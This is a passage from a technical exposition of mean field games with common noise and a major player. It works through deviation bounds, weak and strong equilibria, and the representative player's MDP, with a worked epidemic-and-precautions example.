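
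The argument assumes nothing about π̂, so the deviator's policy may be discontinuous or depend on the whole history of the game. Cui and colleagues' approximation theorem requires the deviator's policy to be Lipschitz too, but insignificance requires this only of the policies of the players who respond.

### The route through the major player

A deviator could also affect the whole population at once by changing a single decision of the government, which responds to the infected share.

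Give the major player shared random draws as well. Let K⁰ be the Lipschitz constant of the rule that produces its action and next state from the distribution. In each period, the probability that the major player does something different in the two copies is at most K⁰Dₜ/N. If that happens, assume the worst, which is a gap of 2 from then on. Adding up these probabilities over the earlier periods gives

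E‖μ̂ₜ − μₜ‖ ≤ (2/N) × [ (1 + K)ᵗ + K⁰ × ((1 + K)ᵗ − 1)/K ].

With K = K⁰ = 0.5 and t = 10, the bound is 0.23 for N = 1,000 and 0.0023 for N = 100,000, about twice the bound without a major player. The effect is still of order 1/N, but it now includes a very unlikely large change as well as small, frequent ones.

Suppose the government forces people to take precautions with a probability equal to twice the infected share of the population. In a city of a million with 20% infected, one more case raises this probability by two in a million. Precautions reduce the risk to each of the 800,000 healthy residents from 4% to 2.4%, which prevents 12,800 infections on average in that period. By making precautions slightly more likely, the extra case therefore prevents about 0.026 infections on average.

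Djete and Touzi (2026) note in *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* that nearly all approximation results in the field bound the average gain from deviating, which allows rare but large departures from the predicted payoff. The average is the right measure here because the player maximises expected reward.

A deviator has no such influence over common noise such as the season, which is identical in both copies.

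### Influence of order 1/N, scatter of order 1/√N

A finite population departs from its predicted distribution even if nobody deviates. If each of N residents is independently infected with probability 20%, the number infected has a standard deviation of √(0.16 N), which is 4 people in a population of 100, 40 in a population of 10,000 and 400 in a population of a million. A single deviator directly changes the count by one, whatever the population size. As a share of the population, the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the deviator's direct effect shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

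The two-copies method separates the deviator's effect from random fluctuations because both copies use the same random draws. Any random excess of infections in one copy also occurs in the other, except among the few players whose states differ, so the fluctuations cancel. They remain when one compares a finite population with its infinite limit, which is why the ε in the ε-Nash theorem is usually of order 1/√N, even though a deviator's influence is only of order 1/N.

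Both orders, 1/N and 1/√N, appear in the proof by Fontana and colleagues, who also let one player deviate while the others keep their feedback rules and everyone keeps the same noise. They split the mean-square distance between the population's average state and its limit into three parts. The deviator's own weight contributes at most c/N² for some constant c, the others' response at most c/N, and the scatter of independent players at most c/N. The square roots are of order 1/N for the first part and 1/√N for the other two. The bound on the others' response is an overestimate because it averages squared changes over all N players, including the deviator, whose large change adds a term of order 1/N. Treating the deviator separately would reduce this bound to c/N², but the total would still be of order 1/N because of the scatter.

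Central limit theorems describe the scatter more exactly. *Convergence, Fluctuations and Large Deviations for finite state Mean Field Games* (2017) proves one for √N(μᴺₜ − μₜ), where μᴺₜ is the distribution when N players follow their equilibrium and μₜ is its limit. This scaled difference converges to a random limit, so the scatter shrinks at exactly the rate 1/√N.

*From the master equation to mean field game limit theory* (2018) compares two populations of N players. In one, the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, so each accounts for their own small influence. In the other, they follow the control rule from the infinite-population limit. If the limit game is smooth enough, the two populations fluctuate in the same way on the 1/√N scale, so even when every player accounts for their own influence, the effect is negligible compared with random fluctuations.

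### Models with a continuum of players

An older approach in economics assumes that individuals are negligible. Aumann (1964), in *Markets with a Continuum of Traders*, objected that theories of perfect competition treat each trader's influence as negligible but use finitely many traders, for whom this cannot be exactly true. Aumann instead represented the traders as the points of the interval from 0 to 1 and replaced sums over traders with integrals. Changing a function at one point leaves its integral unchanged, so a single trader has exactly no influence. This requires a set of traders without atoms, meaning that no single trader has positive weight. For markets that include a firm as large as General Motors, Aumann suggested combining a continuum with a few individually significant traders, which resembles a game with a major player.

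In a continuum, each player is insignificant by definition, so there is no need to prove that the effect of one player's deviation doesn't snowball. Carmona and Podczeck (2021) also point out in *Strict pure strategy Nash equilibria in large finite-player games* that the distribution of all players is the same as the distribution of everyone but one. With N players, these two distributions differ by up to 2/N.

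Carmona and Podczeck give an example in which ignoring one player's effect on the population changes the set of equilibria. Each of n players chooses a number between 0 and 1, and everyone's payoff is the average of all the choices. If everyone chooses 0, a player who switches to 1 gains only 1/n, so "everyone chooses 0" is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε = 1/n. Yet choosing 1 is strictly better for every player, whatever the others do and however large n is, because it raises the average. In the continuum version, one player's choice doesn't affect the average, so players have no reason to prefer one choice over another and every profile is an exact equilibrium.

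As a remedy, Barlo and Carmona (2011), in *Strategic behavior in non-atomic games*, propose perturbing the continuum game so that each player believes they alone have a small positive effect on the outcome. In the averaging game, a player with this belief chooses 1, however small the effect is.

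## When the population's distribution is itself random

Suppose someone tosses a fair coin before the game begins. On heads, each resident of a city is ill with probability 0.4, and on tails with probability 0.3, independently of the others once the coin has landed. Each resident has a 35% chance of illness overall, the same as in a second city where residents fall ill independently with probability 0.35 and there is no coin. The standard deviation of the ill share is very different in the two cities:

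| Residents | Without the coin | With the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.048 | 0.069 |
| 10,000 | 0.0048 | 0.0502 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.0500 |

With the coin, the variance of the ill share is 0.225/N + 0.0025. The first term comes from individual luck, which cancels out as the city grows. The second comes from the coin and does not depend on N, because the coin moves everyone's risk in the same direction. In a city of a million, the ill share is very close to either 30% or 40% and almost never close to 35%.

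The coin correlates the residents' illnesses, as the season did in the epidemic. The correlation between two residents is only about 1.1%, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of residents, so in a large city these correlations account for nearly all of the variance.

### Independence given the common noise

The residents are conditionally independent, meaning that they are independent given the result of the coin toss, so the law of large numbers applies separately for heads and for tails. The empirical distribution therefore converges to the conditional distribution of one player's state given the common noise, as Carmona, Delarue and Lacker explain in *Mean field games with common noise* (2014).

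De Finetti's theorem gives a converse. For any infinite exchangeable sequence of players, there is some information G such that the players are independent and identically distributed given G, and their empirical distribution converges with probability one to the distribution of a single player given G. The players therefore behave as if they shared something like a coin. The theorem can fail for a finite sequence. If exactly one of two people is ill, and each is equally likely to be ill, they are exchangeable, but their illnesses are negatively correlated, which is impossible if they are independent and identically distributed given a shared coin.

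Carmona and Zhu (2014), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, use the theorem to guess the form of the limit. Minor players who face the same major player and respond in the same way should be exchangeable, so their distribution should converge to a conditional distribution. The theorem does not identify G, so Carmona and Zhu take it to be the noise that drives the major player's state. They then prove that the minor players become independent given that noise, which is a conditional form of propagation of chaos.

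### The transition operator

In discrete time, one formula describes how the random mean field moves. Cui and colleagues define a transition operator T, which gives the next mean field when all the minor players use π:

μₜ₊₁(x′) = Tₜ^π(x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μₜ)(x′) = Σₓ μₜ(x) Σᵤ πₜ(u | x, x⁰ₜ, μₜ) P(x′ | x, u, x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μₜ).

A share μₜ(x) of the players is in state x, a fraction πₜ of them choose action u, and a fraction P of those move to x′. Summing over states and actions gives the share in x′ next period. In a finite population this sum is the expected share, but the players move independently given the present states and actions, so the actual share's deviation from it vanishes as N grows. Huang (2012), in *Mean Field Stochastic Games with Discrete States and Mixed Players*, proved this convergence, with probability one, for a similar model in which the major player affects the minor players only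 through their costs.

The operator is deterministic. Suppose 20% of residents are infected and nobody takes precautions. In high season, if the government does not force precautions, the infected share next period is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 22.8%. In low season it is 21.5%.

The mean field is still random to a minor player because its inputs are random. Residents choose at the same moment as the government, so if the government randomises, they don't know which u⁰ will enter the formula. Even if the government never forces precautions, future seasons are uncertain. Starting from 20% in high season, the infected share is certain to be 22.8% after one period. After two periods, it is 25.9% if the season stays high (probability 0.96) and 24.5% if it turns low (probability 0.04). The possible paths keep branching in later periods.

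All this uncertainty comes from the major player's states and actions, and the mean field can be written as a function of them by substituting the formula into itself:

μ₂ = T₁^π(x⁰₁, u⁰₁, T₀^π(x⁰₀, u⁰₀, μ₀)),

and so on for later periods. For a fixed π and a known μ₀, the history of the major player's states and actions up to period t − 1 therefore determines μₜ exactly.

### What the representative player must observe

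Without common noise, the mean field follows a path that players can compute in advance, so the date determines the distribution. A policy can therefore depend only on the date and the player's own state.

With common noise, this is not enough, even if the player also sees the current season. Suppose two cities start with 20% infected, and nobody takes precautions or is forced to. One city has ten periods of high season while the other has ten of low season, and then both are in high season. The infected share is now 56% in the first city and 38% in the second, so a healthy resident's risk of infection is 11.3% in the first and 7.6% in the second, although the date and season are the same. Huang calls this problem the lack of sufficient statistics and solves it by adding the mean field, which summarises the major player's past influence, to the state of each player's problem.

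The representative player must therefore observe x, x⁰, and either the current mean field or the history that produced it. The history is usually less practical, since even two seasons and two government actions give more than a million possible histories after ten periods. Cui and colleagues use histories in their convergence proof for a learning algorithm, but in their computations they condition policies on the mean field, rounded to one of a finite set of values.

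Players don't need to observe the population's distribution, at least in the limit. In Huang's model, they know the initial distribution and see the major player's state, so they can compute the mean field themselves. But the result depends on the policy π that everyone uses. For example, the same history of seasons leads to a different infected share if residents are more cautious.

### Convergence in distribution

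When the mean field is deterministic, one can prove that the expected gap E‖μᴺₜ − μₜ‖ between it and the empirical distribution goes to zero. With common noise, the finite game and its limit are both random, and the gap may not go to zero. In the coin example, suppose the city and the limiting model use separate coins. Half the time the coins land differently, and then the ill shares differ by about ten percentage points, no matter how many residents there are. The ill share still has about the same probability distribution in both systems, since in each it is about 30% half the time and about 40% half the time.

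This weaker kind of agreement is convergence in distribution. Let f be a Lipschitz function of the deviating player's state and action, the major player's state and action, and the distribution. Cui and colleagues prove that the expected value of f in the finite game converges to its expected value in the limit, uniformly over the permitted Lipschitz policies. This is enough to compare policies, because players maximise expected rewards and each period's reward is such a function.

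A stronger result is possible if both systems use the same shared noise. Carmona and Zhu set up their continuous-time proof this way and show that each player's path in the finite game gets close to its limiting counterpart in mean square.

### Strong and weak equilibria

Common noise also makes it harder to prove that an equilibrium exists. Let B be the common noise and leave out the major player's choices for now. Carmona and colleagues describe the search for an equilibrium in three steps:

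1. Fix a random path μ for the distribution.
2. Find the representative player's optimal policy against μ, and compute the conditional distribution of that player's state given B.
3. Look for a μ that this procedure returns unchanged.

A solution is called a strong equilibrium if μ = Law(X | B), where μ is the mean field, X is the path of the representative player's state, and B is the common noise. The common noise then determines the whole path of the mean field.

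The usual existence proofs rely on fixed-point theorems, which require continuity. But in step 2, a small change in the joint distribution of X and B can greatly change the conditional distribution of X given B. For example, let B be a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. In game n, everyone is ill if the n-th binary digit of B is 1, and nobody is ill if it is 0. The probability of illness given B is therefore 0 or 1 in every game. But late digits give almost no information about the approximate size of B, so as n grows, the pair formed by B and its n-th digit converges in distribution to the pair formed by B and an independent fair coin flip. In the limit, the probability of illness given B is 1/2.

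The mean field in this limit is either "everyone is ill" or "nobody is ill", and B does not determine which. It has picked up randomness that is not in the common noise. It violates μ = Law(X | B), but it satisfies the weaker condition

μ = Law(X | B, μ),

in which players condition on the mean field as well as on the noise. This is the consistency condition for a weak equilibrium. In de Finetti's terms, the information G now includes more than the common noise.

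If the noise has only finitely many possible outcomes, conditioning on it causes no such jumps. Carmona and colleagues therefore replace B with a finite approximation, prove that an equilibrium exists for it, and then refine the approximation. The limit is an equilibrium, but the digit example shows why it may be only a weak one. *Mean field games with common noise and degenerate idiosyncratic noise* (2022) also starts from a discretised problem and obtains weak solutions, in a setting where the players' individual noise may vanish. In the epidemic without a government, the season has finitely many possible histories over 300 periods, so the difficulty does not arise if policies may depend on the whole history.

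A weak equilibrium is strong if the mean field has only one possible path given the noise, because the noise then determines that path. Carmona and colleagues prove a version of this principle. They also show that this uniqueness holds under a monotonicity condition due to Lasry and Lions, which roughly means that players prefer less crowded states.

The extra randomness could represent a public signal, such as a rumour, that has no direct effect on anyone's rewards but coordinates what people do. Lacker (2014), in *A general characterization of the mean field limit for stochastic differential games*, gives a reason to keep it, since limits of approximate equilibria in finite games are weak equilibria and can be random even without common noise. Bayraktar, He and colleagues (2026), in *Mean-field games with rough common noise*, consider it a drawback because the common noise is supposed to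 be the only source of uncertainty about the population as a whole. They fix a single path of the common noise and prove that an equilibrium with a deterministic mean field exists for it. This does not immediately solve the original game, because a player facing a fixed path can use its future values to plan, while players in the original game learn the noise as it unfolds. Under additional assumptions, Bayraktar and colleagues prove that every weak equilibrium of the original game is strong, without requiring the equilibrium to be unique.

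### The major player's separate problem

If the season is the only shared influence, every player can treat the random path of the mean field as given, because nobody chooses the season. A government that makes choices cannot treat the path as given, because its own actions change it. In the city of a million, forcing precautions for one period prevents about 12,800 infections even if no resident changes their behaviour, and no single resident could have an effect of this size.

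Cui and colleagues therefore give the major player a separate MDP, whose state is (x⁰, μ). Its Bellman equation is

V⁰ₜ(x⁰, μ) = max over u⁰ of { r⁰(x⁰, u⁰, μ) + Σ P⁰(y⁰ | x⁰, u⁰, μ) V⁰ₜ₊₁(y⁰, Tₜ^π(x⁰, u⁰, μ)) },

with the sum over the major player's possible next states y⁰. The action u⁰ affects the current reward, the major player's next state and, through T, the next mean field. The minor players' policy π stays fixed, as in any test for a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium is a pair (π, π⁰) in which π is optimal in the representative minor player's MDP and π⁰ is optimal in this one.

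### Competing formulations

Researchers have disagreed about what should stay fixed when the major player considers a deviation.

Some early formulations fixed the path of the mean field in the major player's problem, as in a minor player's. In the epidemic example, a government that takes the infection path as given would never force precautions, because doing so would hurt its reputation and bring no benefit.

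Carmona and Zhu give a small example in which this approach produces the wrong limit. The major player wants to keep its state near zero with little effort. The minor players' states drift in response to the major player's state, and their average in turn affects the major player. The minor players' controls are costly and have no effect, so they choose zero. A major player who takes the minor players' average as given ignores its own influence on that average, and so chooses a different control from one who accounts for it. Carmona and Zhu prove that the finite game's optimal control converges to the one that accounts for this influence. In their formulation, the limit is a game between the major player, who controls the conditional distribution of the minor players, and one representative minor player, who takes that distribution as given.

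The model must also specify whether the minor players react to the major player's deviation. Carmona and Zhu use open-loop controls, which are functions of the underlying noise. If the government deviates, infections change, but residents' precautions remain the same function of the season and their own luck. With closed-loop policies, precautions depend on the observed infected share, so they respond to the deviation. Carmona and Wang (2018), in *An Alternative Approach to Mean Field Game with Major and Minor Players*, treat both cases as a search for a pair of controls that are best responses to each other. They note that open-loop and closed-loop solutions often coincide in the limit when there are only minor players, but apparently not when there is a major one. This makes sense because, in the limit, the others have nothing to react to when one minor player deviates, but they can still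 see the effects of a major player's deviation.

A third possibility is that the minor players settle into a new equilibrium among themselves after each change in the major player's policy. This is a Stackelberg game, in which the major player moves first. Carmona and Wang criticise an earlier formulation of this type, by Bensoussan, Chau and Yam, because only the minor players are in a Nash equilibrium in the corresponding finite game. But a Stackelberg game suits a different situation from a Nash equilibrium, and may be the better model of a government that announces a policy and sticks to it.

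For closed-loop Nash equilibria, the formulations now largely agree. In *Remarks on Nash equilibria in mean field game models*, Cardaliaguet, Cirant and Porretta (2018) define an equilibrium in which the mean field stays fixed when a minor player deviates but changes when the major player does. They compare this definition with the master equations of Lasry and Lions, a pair of equations for the value functions of the major and minor players, which depend on time, the players' states and the distribution μ. A smooth solution of the master equations gives such an equilibrium, and the values of the finite game converge to that solution.

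The same question arose in linear-quadratic games, where dynamics are linear and costs are quadratic. *Linear-Quadratic Mean Field Games with a Major Player* (Huang, 2020) showed that the Nash certainty equivalence method agrees with the master equations and with the limit of finite-game solutions. *LQG Mean Field Games with a Major Agent* (Firoozi, 2020) showed that the method's closed-loop equilibrium also matches that of the probabilistic approach of Carmona and co-authors.

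### Existence and uniqueness with a major player

Carmona and Wang (2018), in *Finite State Mean Field Games with Major and Minor Players*, proved that closed-loop equilibria exist in continuous-time games with finitely many states, under conditions on the dynamics and costs. When players move through a continuous space, the master equations were known until recently to have smooth solutions only over short horizons. Over a long horizon, the reactions of the major player and the population to each other can be mutually reinforcing, and several equilibria may appear.

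In *Major-minor mean field games* (2025), Delarue and Mou proved the first existence and uniqueness result for horizons of any length. They assume the Lasry–Lions monotonicity condition for the minor players and sufficiently strong Brownian noise in the major player's movement. Strong noise spreads out the major player's future positions whatever it does, which makes the value functions smoother and weakens the feedback between the major and minor players. Under further conditions, the required noise level does not depend on the length of the game. The equilibria are strong, so the common noise alone determines the mean field, and the master equations have a unique smooth solution.

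Meynard (2026), in *Lipschitz Solutions to Mean Field Games with a Major Player and Applications*, relaxes the smoothness requirement, so the costs and dynamics need only be Lipschitz, not differentiable with respect to the distribution. Meynard also proves existence and uniqueness for horizons of any length when the major player's noise is strong enough, under a different monotonicity condition that covers the minor and major players jointly. Unlike Delarue and Mou's result for a noise level that works at every horizon, Meynard's does not require the influence between the two sides to weaken over time, but it restricts more strongly how the players' costs and dynamics fit together.

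Neither theorem applies to the epidemic game, where time is discrete and the government chooses from a finite list. For such games, Cui and colleagues suggest computing a candidate equilibrium and checking its exploitability for both the government and the residents. They prove that the exploitability computed with rounded distributions approaches the true value as the rounding gets finer, if the rewards, transition probabilities and policies are Lipschitz.

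## The representative player's decision problem and the equilibrium it defines

In the limit of infinitely many players, one minor player's search for a better policy is a Markov decision process. Its state is the triple (x, x⁰, μ) of the player's own state, the major player's state and the mean field. The player chooses only the action u. The policy π that all the other minor players use and the major player's policy π⁰ stay fixed during the search.

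### The minor player's MDP

In the model of Cui and colleagues, the player chooses u without seeing u⁰, which the major player chooses at the same time with probability π⁰ₜ(u⁰ | x⁰, μ). Rewards and moves then follow the rules of the finite game, with the mean field replacing the empirical distribution. The transition operator T gives the next mean field, Tₜ^π(x⁰, u⁰, μ).

Let Vₜ(x, x⁰, μ) be the most the player can expect to collect from time t onward. Then V_T = 0, and for earlier times

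Vₜ(x, x⁰, μ) = maxᵤ Σ π⁰ₜ(u⁰ | x⁰, μ) { r(x, u, x⁰, u⁰, μ) + Σ P(x′ | x, u, x⁰, u⁰, μ) P⁰(y⁰ | x⁰, u⁰, μ) Vₜ₊₁(x′, y⁰, Tₜ^π(x⁰, u⁰, μ)) },

where the first sum runs over u⁰ and the second over x′ and y⁰.

The action u appears in r and P but not in P⁰ or T, because an insignificant player cannot change the major player's next state or the next mean field. The others' policy π appears only in T, so their behaviour matters to the player only through its effect on μ.

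The current triple and u determine the probabilities for the next triple, so the player gains nothing by remembering earlier periods, as in the finite game. Saldi and colleagues prove a version of this for games in which the mean field is not random. They also show that for any population path a history-dependent policy can generate, some policy without memory generates the same path.

The average over u⁰ must be taken over the whole expression in braces, because u⁰ can affect both a resident's own health and the city's infected share. Suppose the government tosses a coin to decide whether to force precautions. If it forces them, an unprotected resident is less likely to fall ill today and the infected share will be lower tomorrow, so staying healthy tends to coincide with a lower infected share. A resident who averaged the two separately would misjudge the value of staying healthy.

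### Optimality, consistency and the major player's condition

Write J(π̂; π, π⁰) for the expected total reward of a player who uses π̂ while all the other minor players use π and the major player uses π⁰. For games without a major player, Höfer and colleagues define an equilibrium by two requirements, which they call optimality and consistency. With a major player there is a third:

- Optimality: J(π; π, π⁰) ≥ J(π̂; π, π⁰) for every alternative π̂.
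- Consistency: the mean field starts at μ₀ and follows μₜ₊₁ = Tₜ^π(x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μₜ), with the same π as in the optimality condition.
- The major player's optimality: J⁰(π, π⁰) ≥ J⁰(π, π̂⁰) for every alternative π̂⁰, where J⁰ is the major player's expected total reward and μ responds to the deviation.

Consistency is easier to grasp with two distributions in view, which *Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (2026) keeps apart in its notation. One is μₜ, the distribution of the population. The other, call it ρₜ, holds the probabilities of the deviating player's own state, given the common noise so far. It evolves by

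ρₜ₊₁(x′) = Σₓ ρₜ(x) Σᵤ π̂ₜ(u | x, x⁰ₜ, μₜ) P(x′ | x, u, x⁰ₜ, u⁰ₜ, μₜ).

This is the formula for μₜ₊₁ with ρₜ in place of μₜ and π̂ in place of π. The infection risk still depends on μₜ, because the deviator is exposed to the rest of the population. If π̂ = π and the player's starting state is drawn from μ₀, then ρₜ = μₜ at every date. In equilibrium, therefore, the representative player's probability of being in each state equals the share of the population in that state.

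Saldi and colleagues remark that mean field games are not games in the strict sense, but one-person control problems with a constraint on the distribution of the state. The player takes μ as given and optimises, and the solution must then reproduce that μ to satisfy the constraint μ = ρ. The constraint is not imposed on the optimisation itself, because the player would then be choosing the population's path along with their own, which no resident can do.

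The three conditions restrict π only in situations that can arise under (π, π⁰). If the infected share never reaches 90%, for example, the optimality condition doesn't restrict what π prescribes there. With only minor players this is harmless, since no single resident can push the city to 90%. A government could, and whether it would want to depends on how residents would react at that point. In principle, π could deter the government with a reaction that no resident would find worth carrying out. Höfer and colleagues avoid this kind of problem in their setting by using Markov perfect equilibrium, which requires policies to be optimal even at distributions that the equilibrium never reaches.

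### An epidemic with two decisions

A two-period version of the epidemic is small enough to solve by hand. Half the population is infected at date 0. Residents choose whether to protect themselves at dates 0 and 1, and the game ends at date 2. In each period a fair coin decides whether the season is high or low, and everyone sees the season before choosing. A healthy resident without protection catches the disease with probability 0.8μ in a high season and 0.4μ in a low one, where μ is the infected share. Protection costs 0.3 and fully prevents infection. An infected resident stays infected with probability 0.6 and otherwise recovers. Being infected costs 1 at each of dates 1 and 2. There is no government, so the major player's state is just the season and there is no optimality condition for that player.

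At date 1, the only infection cost still to come is at date 2. A healthy resident compares the 0.3 cost of protection with the expected infection cost without it, which is 0.8μ₁ in a high season and 0.4μ₁ in a low season. Protection is the better choice if μ₁ is above 0.375 in a high season or above 0.75 in a low season.

Now take the costs from date 1 onward, before the date-1 season is known. An infected resident pays 1 at once and 1 more with probability 0.6, which makes 1.6. A healthy resident expects to pay

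c(μ₁) = ½ min(0.3, 0.8μ₁) + ½ min(0.3, 0.4μ₁).

Going unprotected at date 0 therefore adds (infection risk) × (1.6 − c(μ₁)) to the player's expected loss, which we compare with 0.3. The risk is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 in a high season and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 in a low one. Because μ₁ depends on what everybody else does at date 0, we have to guess the equilibrium and then check it.

We guess that healthy residents protect themselves at date 0 in a high season but not in a low one. After a high season, no one else falls ill, and the infected share is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. After a low season, a fifth of the healthy half fall ill, and the share is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40.

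Checking the high season first, c(0.30) = ½ × 0.24 + ½ × 0.12 = 0.18. Going unprotected costs 0.4 × (1.6 − 0.18) = 0.568, far more than 0.3, so the resident protects. In the low season, c(0.40) = ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.16 = 0.23, where the first term is the price of protection because 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.32 exceeds it. Going unprotected costs 0.2 × (1.6 − 0.23) = 0.274, a little less than 0.3, so the resident does not protect. Both choices match the guess. The whole equilibrium is:

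| Season at date 0 | Choice at date 0 | μ₁ | High season at date 1 | Low season at date 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | protect | 0.30 | risk 0.24, no protection | risk 0.12, no protection |
| Low | no protection | 0.40 | risk 0.32, protect | risk 0.16, no protection |

The distributions μ and ρ differ if one resident deviates from this policy. Suppose this resident is infected at date 0 with probability one half, like everybody else, but never uses protection. After a high season, the resident is infected with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 50%, while 30% of the city's residents are infected.

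There is no other equilibrium at date 0. Whatever fraction of the healthy protect themselves, μ₁ ends up between 0.30 and 0.50 after a high season and between 0.30 and 0.40 after a low one. The loss from going unprotected is then at least 0.54 in a high season and at most 0.284 in a low one, so the best choice does not depend on that fraction.

### Planning on the average

The equilibrium choice at date 1 depends on the previous season as well as the current one. In a high season, residents protect themselves if the previous season was low but not if it was high, because the infected share differs between the two cases.

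Suppose a resident ignores this and plans on the average infected share, which is ½ × 0.30 + ½ × 0.40 = 0.35. Even in a high season the risk then seems to be 0.8 × 0.35 = 0.28, less than the price of protection, so the resident never protects at date 1. Not protecting is the right choice in three of the four possible sequences of seasons. When a high season follows a low one, however, the true risk is 0.32, and the resident loses 0.02 by not protecting.

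A resident who sees μ₁ has a cost of 0.24 in the milder of the two high-season cases and 0.30 in the other, an average of 0.27. A resident who plans on an infected share of 0.35 has an average cost of 0.28. The difference is small because the numbers in this example are close together, but the same problem can arise in other examples. The infected share is never 0.35, and the best response to the average of two situations need not be the best response to either.

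Laurière and colleagues call policies that take the distribution as an input master policies. In this example the input is a single number. With ten possible states it would be nine numbers, and if the state were a household's wealth, it would be a whole curve. *Mean Field Games without Rational Expectations* (2025) criticises the assumption that people track the whole distribution in models where it matters to them only through a few quantities, such as prices. In the standard equilibrium with common noise, for example, a household must forecast next year's interest rate by tracking the entire distribution of wealth, even though it has no obvious use for everyone else's bank balance.

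### The same decision among a hundred residents

The low-season choice at date 0 had the smallest margin, 0.274 against 0.3, so it is the most likely to change in a finite population. In a population of 100 residents, exactly 50 of them infected, a healthy resident's risk without protection is again 0.2.

At date 1 the number of infected among the other 99 residents is now random. Each of the 49 other healthy residents falls ill with probability 0.2, and each of the 50 infected stays ill with probability 0.6, so the mean is 39.8 and the standard deviation is about 4.5. The infected share is usually near 40%, but about 30% of the time it is 37% or less. When it is that low, a healthy resident would go unprotected even in a high season, with an expected cost below 0.3.

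Averaging over all these outcomes lowers the expected cost of a healthy resident from date 1 onward to about 0.226, compared with 0.23 in the limit. Staying healthy is therefore worth slightly more, which raises the cost of going unprotected at date 0 to 0.2 × (1.6 − 0.226), or about 0.275. This is still below the 0.3 cost of protection.

The limiting policy therefore passes this test. It is also an exact equilibrium of the 100-player game from this starting point, because the high-season choice at date 0 has a far wider margin and the date 1 comparison of 0.3 with 0.8μ or 0.4μ is the same for any number of residents. Small errors in a resident's expected costs don't change the best action here, since there are only two actions and their expected costs are never close to equal. In a game with finer choices, the policy would usually be only approximately optimal.

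### One optimality condition is not one optimisation

As in the finite game, π is both the policy being tested and the policy everyone else follows. The MDP's transition probabilities depend on μ, which depends on the policy being sought, so solving one MDP does not give the equilibrium.

Suppose nobody ever uses protection. The infected share at date 1 is then 0.50 after a high season and 0.40 after a low one. The best response is to protect in a high season at either date, since at date 1 the infection risks of 0.8 × 0.50 and 0.8 × 0.40 both exceed the protection cost of 0.3. If everyone follows this policy, the infected share at date 1 after a high season falls to 0.30. The infection risk in a second high season is then 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24, which is below the cost of protection, so the policy is not optimal when everyone uses it. A second round of the calculation drops protection in a second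 high season, and a third round changes nothing, so the resulting policy is a fixed point.

Each round required solving one MDP, and the process reached the equilibrium when a round's output matched its input. The rounds need not converge in general, and Cui and colleagues found that they usually cycled in their test games.

There can also be more than one fixed point. For example, suppose the price of protection is 0.28 instead of 0.30 at date 0 in a low season. If nobody protects, μ₁ is 0.40 and going unprotected costs 0.2 × (1.6 − 0.22) = 0.276, so it is best not to protect. If every healthy resident protects, μ₁ is 0.30 and going unprotected costs 0.2 × (1.6 − 0.18) = 0.284, so it is best to protect. Both are equilibria. In a third equilibrium, each healthy resident protects with probability 2/3, so the infected share at date 1 is one third and residents are indifferent between protecting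 and not.

This happens because other people's precautions make one's own more valuable. In a city with less disease, a healthy resident can expect better months ahead, and so has more to lose by falling ill. The third equilibrium also shows why policies must be allowed to randomise. A single resident facing a known μ never needs to randomise, because one of the two actions is always at least as good as the other, but randomising is needed to produce the infected share that the equilibrium requires.

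Substituting the maximising policy for π inside T turns the Bellman equation into a master equation, which determines V and π together. Höfer and colleagues show that, in their setting without common noise, solving this equation is equivalent to finding a Markov perfect equilibrium. Any solution gives an equilibrium path from every starting distribution, even if the solution depends irregularly on μ.

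### The planner's problem

A planner who could set everybody's policy at once would have an ordinary optimisation problem with no fixed point in it. Let a be the rule that the planner gives to the minor players for the current period. The planner's equation, with the major player's policy held fixed, is

Wₜ(x⁰, μ) = maxₐ E{ Σₓ μ(x) Σᵤ a(u | x) r(x, u, x⁰, u⁰, μ) + Wₜ₊₁(y⁰, Tₜ^a(x⁰, u⁰, μ)) },

where E averages over u⁰ and y⁰. The rule a stands inside T, where the representative player's equation has the fixed π. A planner who changes the rule changes the next mean field and so the costs of everyone who will live with it.

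The original epidemic, with protection at 0.3, shows the difference. At date 1 the planner and the residents agree, because an infection at date 2 harms only the person who has it. At date 0 in a low season they don't. Per resident of the city, the expected costs are:

- If nobody protects, 40% are infected at date 1 and 60% healthy, and the cost is 0.40 × 1.6 + 0.60 × 0.23 = 0.778.
- If all the healthy protect, the cost is 0.5 × 0.3 for protection, plus 0.30 × 1.6 + 0.70 × 0.18 from date 1 onward, or 0.756 in total.

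The planner would have everyone protect in both seasons. Residents who are healthy at date 0 benefit even though they pay for the protection, since their expected cost is 0.480 under the planner's rule and 0.504 in equilibrium. Residents who are infected at date 0 also benefit, with an expected cost of 1.032 under the planner's rule and 1.052 in equilibrium, because some of them will recover and then live in a healthier city.

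Yet the planner's rule is not an equilibrium. If everyone else protects, a healthy resident who doesn't saves 0.3 and faces an expected extra cost of 0.284, for a net gain of 0.016, and the city's infected share does not change. Every healthy resident has the same incentive to stop protecting, so residents would not keep to the rule. Averaged over both seasons, the equilibrium costs 0.767 per resident and the planner's rule costs 0.756.

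Replacing π with π̂ throughout the representative player's problem therefore misstates the Nash equilibrium condition, because the policy under test then also drives μ. This replacement gives the planner's solution, which here means too much protection in a low season.

Some situations lie between the two, as when countries each coordinate their own residents and compete with other countries. Lambrecht and Laurière (2025), in *Discrete-Time Mean Field Type Games*, study such games between large teams, with common noise that affects all the teams and noise specific to each. Every team acts as a planner for its own members, so a team's deviation changes its distribution. They turn this into a game among the few teams, whose states are distributions, and prove that it has an equilibrium in stationary closed-loop policies when the sets of states and actions are compact. Individuals and teams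 may both randomise. The theorem gives distribution-dependent policies under common noise, which are hard to obtain when each individual decides alone.

### Does an equilibrium exist?

Without common noise, an equilibrium exists under mild conditions. Höfer and colleagues prove this for any starting distribution. As in the finite game, the proof uses Brouwer's theorem, but here the theorem is applied to the map from a guessed path of the distribution to the path that results when everyone follows the optimal policy against that guess.

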